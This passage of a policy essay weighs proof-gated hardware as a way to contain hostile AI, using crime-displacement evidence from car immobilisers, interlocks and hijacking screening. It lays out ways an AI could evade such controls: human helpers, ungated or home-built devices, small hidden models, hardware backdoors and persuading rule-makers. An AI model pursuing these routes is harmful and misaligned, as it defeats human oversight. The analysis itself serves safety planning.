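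Part of that gap comes from displacement. Once protected cars were on the market, the theft rate for unprotected ones rose by 0.26 on the same scale, or about 30%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about two-thirds.

The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates that car theft fell by 40% overall, counting both the protection of cars with immobilisers and the displacement of some thefts to older cars. It estimates that preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700 in all. The draft cites estimates of €5,000 to €12,000 for the social cost of a vehicle theft, so the rule was good value despite the displacement.

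Some unprotected cars may even have become less likely to be stolen. Thieves took relatively few of the cars made in the last year before a model got an immobiliser. Those cars looked almost the same as protected ones, and nobody can see an immobiliser from the street, so thieves may have avoided both. This resembles the earlier model, in which an AI has to guess which devices have a gate. The evidence is thin because the researchers had no earlier theft rate for these cars to compare with.

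A thief who knew what to look for could pick out an unprotected older car at a glance, because Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was new and some discontinued models never had an immobiliser as standard.

The immobiliser also protected cheap cars much better than expensive ones. It reduced thefts by an estimated half or so in the two cheapest classes and by 15% in the most expensive, a reduction too small to distinguish from zero. Before the device became standard, thieves had taken new cars in the most expensive class about four times as often as those in the cheapest. Some buyers of expensive cars may already have had an immobiliser by then, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. But the pattern also fits the belief of Dutch police investigators that joyriders and people who needed a lift home took cheap cars, while professionals stole expensive ones to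 sell.

Some professional thieves stole the keys first, from showrooms, changing rooms or owners' homes, and others took the car away on a truck. About ten years after the device appeared, thieves found an electronic way to start a car without its original key. Van Ours and Vollaard cite evidence, which they describe as anecdotal, that only a minority of offenders seem to have changed their methods.

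Partial coverage can do more good if it protects the most likely targets first. Farrell and Brown (2016), in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, report that some high-risk vehicles in England and Wales got effective security from the mid-1980s, and they link this to a gradual change in the rate of vehicle crime. The same order makes sense for gates, as long as the ungated devices are less useful to the attacker.

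### A breath test before the engine starts

The alcohol ignition interlock is probably the everyday device most like a proof gate. The driver breathes into a sensor, and the car starts only if the breath contains less than a set amount of alcohol. The driver has to pass a new test before each trip, much as an AI has to send a new proof with each command.

A driver whose car has an alcohol interlock can get around it by either route. A sober friend can breathe into the sensor (the human route), or the driver can borrow a car without an interlock (the substitute route). Courts typically order interlocks for people convicted of drink-driving, so the driver knows that nearly every other car on the road is a substitute.

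An interlock therefore can't stop somebody who is determined to drive drunk and has a second car or a willing friend. It can still make the offence inconvenient at a moment when the driver probably hasn't planned ahead. A friend may refuse, a second car may be across town, and a taxi may be easier than either. A hostile AI would be more likely to have arranged access to ungated equipment in advance.

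### Metal detectors at airports

Hijackers are a better test of the bypass argument because some of them planned carefully and accepted great risks. In January 1973 American airports installed metal detectors. Within about a month, the government had also required police officers at every passenger checkpoint, and the United States and Cuba had agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The agreement mattered because many hijackers only wanted to get to Cuba. Because the three measures came close together, nobody can say how much the detectors achieved alone.

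The measures together seem to have worked well. Eleven hijackings took place from 1973 to 1976, and the economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the new screening.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, modelled the time between 826 hijacking attempts worldwide up to 1985. Converted to percentages, their results show that the rate of new attempts fell by about 61% after the measures of early 1973, and by about 80% for flights from American airports.

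Dugan and colleagues also separated terrorists, who made political, religious or social demands, from everybody else. The rate of attempts by non-terrorists fell by 63%, which was statistically significant, and the rate for terrorists fell by 47%, which wasn't. With only 123 terrorist cases, the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 77% to a rise of about 17%, so the researchers' conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist attempts is too strong. They also note that the difference between the two groups gives only weak support to the idea that terrorists responded less.

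Terrorists also had about 3.6 times the odds of success of other hijackers, and the measures of early 1973 didn't significantly reduce their odds. Success here means reaching the destination without immediate arrest or death. The attacks of 11 September 2001 count as failures under this definition, so it is a poor measure for attackers who don't intend to survive.

Fewer hijackings would be a smaller gain if terrorists switched to other kinds of attack. In a 1993 study, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked for this in records from 1968 to 1988. They examined several types of attack together so that they could compare a fall in one with rises in others. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that kidnappings and other hostage-takings replaced hijackings one for one, so the detectors did not reduce the total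 number of these incidents.

For their review *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations with at least moderately rigorous methods, five of which covered airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, reports that in the pooled results, tighter airport security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

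The close match between 6.25 and 6.8 is weak evidence, for several reasons. The periods were usually quarters, but one study used months. The count of other attacks mixes incidents with deaths, and a single incident can cause many deaths. Enders and Sandler worked on three of the five studies, and four of the five drew on versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, so the five results aren't all independent. Lum and colleagues warn that their pooled figures are for illustration only.

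The one-for-one result is also hard to reconcile with the hijackers' motives. Somebody who hijacked a plane to get to Cuba, or to demand a ransom and parachute out, had little reason to storm an embassy instead. If most of the people deterred by the detectors were like this, terrorists switching to other attacks can't explain a one-for-one replacement. However, Enders and Sandler studied international terrorism, while Dugan and colleagues included every kind of hijacking, so the two sets of records cover different events. Some terrorists probably did switch, but other causes may have increased kidnappings in the same years.

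Displacement can also make the harm worse. In an article by NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concludes that terrorists who attacked people instead of facilities may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm to people. A gate could likewise increase harm if it led an AI to switch from a well-understood device to a more dangerous one.

### Who gives up?

Most crime-prevention research is encouraging about displacement. In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit. Van Ours and Vollaard cite the review for its finding that displacement is often limited, where it occurs at all. The review also examined the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which targets without a check become safer too. The Dutch cars that only looked protected may be an example.

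Mayhew and colleagues describe a case in which even very strong motives didn't lead most people to another method. The suicide rate in Birmingham, England, fell by 45% between 1963 and 1969, from 122 to 67 per million people, as the gas supplied to homes became much less toxic. Deaths by violent methods didn't rise to replace those from gas. Some people may have tried other means and survived because hospitals had become better at saving them, but many evidently didn't look for a substitute for the most familiar method. The change in the gas supply also protected whole households without anyone having to buy or install a device.

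People give up for reasons that might not apply to an AI. A thief who has learned one method needs time to learn another, and may be afraid of confronting an owner to get the keys. Someone who takes a car just to get home that night can walk instead. A capable AI can study many methods at once and isn't tired, drunk or in a hurry. The finding that displacement is usually limited is therefore good evidence about careless or impulsive people, including those who use AI to cause trouble on a whim, but weak evidence about a hostile AI.

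Professional thieves are a closer match. In Britain, the share of stolen cars that were never recovered grew in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that theft for profit was increasing while steering locks held back joyriders. Some of the missing cars were insurance frauds arranged by their owners, who were another human route around the locks because they had the keys.

Terrorists may be an even closer comparison. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, describes networks that probe governments for the weakest defence and then send their best team to exploit it. He writes that when the authorities concentrate on a likely target, terrorists often strike a less closely watched one. He points out that the United States had only one international terrorist incident on its own soil from 1998 to 2000, in 1999, but terrorists attacked American interests 111 times in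 1998, 169 times in 1999 and 200 times in 2000, almost always abroad.

These numbers are consistent with displacement but don't prove it. Terrorists had attacked American interests about as often in many earlier years, and people abroad may have been nearer to the groups that wanted to harm them. Sandler also assumes that terrorists plan rationally, so his account is better at explaining how a determined attacker could use gaps in coverage than at measuring how often this happens.

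How easily an attacker can switch to another target or method also depends on what the attacker wants. Terrorists who want publicity or the release of prisoners can take hostages on a plane, in an embassy or in a private house. A thief who has promised a buyer a particular new car has fewer choices, but can still steal the key. An AI that wanted money or influence would have many options, like the terrorists, while one that needed a particular virus would have fewer, like the thief.

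The Dutch results for expensive cars are probably a better guide to how well gates would stop a hostile AI than the average 40% drop in thefts. The immobiliser cut thefts of expensive cars by an estimated 15%, and may not have cut them at all, even though every new car had one by 1998. Wider coverage alone wouldn't have fixed this, because a professional with a stolen key could still drive away a protected car. Professional thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way past the device, and a capable AI might find a flaw in a gate much faster.

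## What would it take to gate nearly every device?

Even if every new device had a gate from today, most of the old ones would keep working for years. Gates might cover 90% of AI chips in under three years, but reaching the same share of industrial valves could take more than forty. The last few per cent would be harder to cover, because some people build their own equipment and some countries may refuse to take part.

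### Waiting for old machines to wear out

Suppose a law requires a gate on every new device, and nobody touches the ones already in use. If a fraction d of the old devices retires each year, (1 − d)ᵗ of them are left after t years. Meanwhile the total number of devices grows at a yearly rate g, so there are (1 + g)ᵗ times as many as before. Dividing the first by the second gives the ungated share:

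((1 − d) / (1 + g))ᵗ

Most of the rates in the table are guesses. The exception is the growth rate for 3D printers, roughly 40% a year since 2012, which is derived from an industry estimate that Lieb cites.

| Equipment | Retires each year | Growth each year | Time to 90% coverage | Old devices left then | Time to 99% coverage | Old devices left then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial valves | 5% | 0% | 45 years | 10% | 90 years | 1% |
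| 3D printers | 10% | 40% | 5 years | 58% | 10 years | 33% |
| AI chips | 20% | 100% | 2.5 years | 57% | 5 years | 33% |

Steering locks in cars provide a rough check. Mayhew and colleagues forecast that 81% of cars in London would have them within about nine years, which implies that the share without them would shrink by about a sixth each year. At that rate, coverage would reach 90% after about 13 years and 99% after about 25, a pace between those for valves and printers.

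The columns for old devices matter because growth doesn't remove any old devices. When coverage of AI chips reaches 90% in this example, 57% of the old chips still work, so an AI that needs only one device and knows which models are ungated has lost very little.

Against that AI, the important date is when the last ungated device stops working. If there are 10,000 old DNA synthesizers and 5% of those remaining are retired each year, the expected number left falls to one after about 180 years. This is probably too long, since old machines break down more often and manufacturers stop making parts for them. But an AI could pay somebody to repair a retired machine left in a storeroom.

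Governments could set owners a deadline for adding gates, as West Germany did for anti-theft devices on older cars, or buy the old devices back rather than wait for them to wear out. If a buy-back removed half of the remaining ungated synthesizers each year, the expected number left would fall to one after about 13 years. The later years would be the hardest, because the remaining owners would include those who wanted an ungated machine.

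### A standard for every factory

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global industry standard under which powerful hardware would run code only if it comes with a proof that it follows the rules. The rules would be stricter where the risk is greater. They compare this to the way a drug company has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration that a product is safe before selling it. The developer of a potentially harmful AI would have to meet a similar test, but the hardware would enforce the result automatically.

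Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, where old equipment is less of an obstacle. There are relatively few such sites, and governments know where most of them are, so they could replace the equipment without waiting for it to wear out. Tegmark and Omohundro add that controlling the supply of AI chips, their next priority, could also limit how fast the most advanced AI improves.

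Building the gate in at the factory has a big advantage over asking owners to install one, because if a chip plant sells only gated chips, its customers get them whether or not their governments have signed an agreement. This works well when very few plants make the device, as with advanced chips. It works much less well for valves or printers, because a new factory could open to serve customers who don't want a gate.

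Tegmark and Omohundro also describe chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could stop any machine by withholding new ones. So if one generation of gates proved flawed, the regulator could retire it within days instead of years. The scheme would not affect chips made before it began.

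### The devices that never get a gate

The calculation so far assumes that every new device has a gate. If a share u of new devices doesn't, the ungated share of devices in use falls towards u and stays there. For example, if countries that make 10% of new drones reject the standard, worldwide coverage can't go above 90%. Other countries could ban imports of ungated drones, but an AI could still pay somebody to use them where they are legal.

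Home-built equipment has the same effect. Suppose people build 2% of new 3D printers at home without a gate, and the other rates are those in the table. After ten years, coverage would be about 97%, but about 2.8 million printers would still be ungated (about 1 million old and 1.7 million home-built), compared with 3 million at the start. Growth of 40% a year may not last ten years, but the example shows that coverage can be high while the number of ungated devices hardly changes.

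A government might stay out because it doesn't trust foreign gates. Omohundro has a good answer for software: anybody can check a proof, so a country can use code from a rival's AI without trusting the rival. Hardware is harder to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which somebody adds a hidden capacitor to a chip, where a rare instruction charges it until it opens a backdoor. They want researchers to develop chips whose structure makes such changes detectable, but until those exist, a government could reasonably worry that somebody else could control an imported gate.

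### One infrastructure for every AI

Omohundro's long-term plan goes further than a standard by requiring all AI systems to run on a single infrastructure with proven properties, which would include the data centres and the factories that supply them. People could do as they liked provided they didn't harm one another or the infrastructure. He thinks this arrangement could put absolute limits on the world's total computing power, what AI systems can do by themselves, and their ability to improve themselves without control.

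A single design has an advantage against an AI that needs only one weak device. If 100 manufacturers each designed their own gate, the AI would have 100 chances to find a serious flaw, while a shared design would give it only one. But a flaw in the shared design would affect every device in the world. Omohundro cites Sinkclose, a flaw revealed in 2024 that affects AMD processors going back to 2006.

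Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raised a related worry with Omohundro in August 2024. In Dai's experience, cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure and then find that the proof is wrong, or that their formal definition of "secure" missed something. They have had decades to improve their definitions, and Dai expects safety to be harder to define. AI systems can now find and check proofs far better than they could in 2024, but this helps much more with wrong proofs than with incomplete definitions.

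AI systems could also hide outside the infrastructure, so Omohundro suggested privacy-preserving sensors. For example, a sensor on a power line might report only unregistered sites that draw more than 10 megawatts.

If each chip used about a kilowatt, including cooling, that sensor would detect a hidden site with 10,000 chips but miss one with 1,000. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller sites but also flag more ordinary factories. Even if each sensor gave only one false alarm every ten years, a million sensors would produce about 270 a day, and each might mean an inspection in a country that didn't want inspectors.

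Small AI systems would escape almost any sensor of this kind. Omohundro noted in 2024 that one of Meta's Llama models could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. A model that small is far weaker than the leading ones. The sensors could limit large hidden projects, but they would not find every hidden AI.

A small group would probably have to control the infrastructure's rules, and an AI could try to manipulate its members. With the token scheme, whoever issued the tokens could shut down every AI system that relied on them. Requiring signatures from several governments would make the system harder to capture, but if all of them had to sign, any one could block an urgent repair.

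### The years in between

Omohundro has written that the move to proven infrastructure may involve great hardship and loss of life, because older systems will be vulnerable to attack before their replacements are in place. He doubts that society will replace its voting machines or the controllers that run power grids and trains until a disaster forces it to. He advises preparing detailed plans now, so that they are ready when people demand them.

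Disasters sometimes produce quick action, but a plan that starts after a disaster can't prevent that disaster, and the table suggests that a lot of old equipment would survive for years afterwards. Attackers may also turn to unprotected devices once others have protection, as the Dutch immobiliser study found with cars. Announcing a deadline could make this worse by encouraging people to stock up. If 10,000 ungated synthesizers were in use, buyers rushed to get another 1,000 before the ban, and 5% were retired each year, the total would take about two years to fall back to 10,000.

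In 2024 Omohundro and Goldhaber sketched a hopeful scenario. In 2025, people would adapt an open AI model to write verified software and hardware designs, and others would use it to replace the world's flawed code. Chipmakers would then change their hardware to run AI models only if they obeyed proven constraints. The timetable was too optimistic, but the software part now looks realistic, since AI systems can prove security properties of widely used code.

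The hardware part is much slower, because even if AI could design a better valve in an afternoon, somebody would still have to shut down the factory and install it. A commenter on their plan estimated that it would take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commenter was less worried about producing the proofs than about changing people's habits and upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work, though he agreed that people's response was the biggest unknown.

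### What would users have to give up?

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that provable safety may be inconvenient and very expensive. They put the world's economic output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion. If gates would almost certainly prevent extinction, even $50 trillion might be reasonable. But the case for spending that much is weaker if an AI could still get around the gates through human helpers or a home-built device, since the same money might buy more safety elsewhere.

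For some equipment, such as 3D printers, the main obstacle would be finding every unit and stopping people from building more, rather than money. Buying all 3 million 3D printers at an average of $1,000 each would cost about $3 billion.

Checking proofs shouldn't slow computers down much. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could record which programs it has checked, so that it checks each only once. The greater loss would be to users' freedom. A standard that covered every computer able to run a useful AI model would cover most of the computers people own. A student who wrote a short program would need a proof before running it. An AI could often supply one, but the student would then depend on the AI, and on whoever wrote the rules, to use their own computer.

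Peter McCluskey describes a more basic problem for AI developers in *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. Training a neural network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, but the proposed chips wouldn't run unproven code. McCluskey suggests that a developer might have to prove that no information about the network could leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. Even if that were possible, engineers couldn't test a network to find out why its proof had failed.

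### Would a pause do the same job?

McCluskey's point implies that strict gates on AI chips could pause AI development. McCluskey guesses that progress would stop for one to ten years if insurers demanded proofs of safety for advanced chips. The pause might end because developers produced the proofs or governments could no longer enforce the rules.

McCluskey gave the strategy roughly a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that would happen. If the chance of coordination were 10%, the overall chance of success through this route would be about 5%. The estimate is three years old, and AI has since become much better at proving things, which should raise it somewhat. But the leading AI systems are still neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro themselves consider too messy to verify easily.

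Omohundro and Goldhaber argued that if the United States paused, China or another country could get ahead by continuing, and they presented provable safety as an answer to this weakness. Dai asked how their plan could replace a pause when the social mechanisms they proposed to verify, such as voting systems and prediction markets, would do nothing about problems like AI-designed bioweapons.

Omohundro replied that these were only first steps, and that more ambitious safeguards would need unbreakable hardware underneath them. He would welcome a pause if one were possible, and had signed the 2023 open letter calling for one, but he didn't think the letter had slowed anything down. He considers a pause unstable and expects to gain a little time from it at best, which he would use to develop provable safety. He left open what would protect people before the gates were ready.

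Dai had a deeper reason for doubt, arguing in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) that attackers have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography. Dai imagined a hostile AI using a convincing but false argument to persuade someone in an impregnable fortress to adopt the AI's goals. It is hard to call that person secure, even though the walls are intact. Gating every device would not solve this problem, because the people who make the rules could still be persuaded.

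The objection that other countries would cheat applies to gates at least as much as to a pause. A pause on training the largest models needs cooperation from the few companies and governments with enough chips, while gating nearly every device also needs cooperation from millions of owners. But a country can benefit from protecting its own laboratories with gates even if its rivals do nothing, whereas a country that pauses alone may fall behind.

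The two policies could also begin the same way. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, calls a global pause infeasible and wants governments to start by monitoring computing power and building towards international regulation. Governments would need much of the same information to gate AI chips, because they can't replace old chips without knowing where those chips are.

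How much a pause would help depends on the device. In five years, coverage of valves would rise only to about 23%. Coverage of AI chips would reach 99% if the total kept doubling every year, but only 67% if the pause also stopped the total from growing, because there would be fewer new chips relative to old ones. In both cases, about a third of the old chips would still be working.
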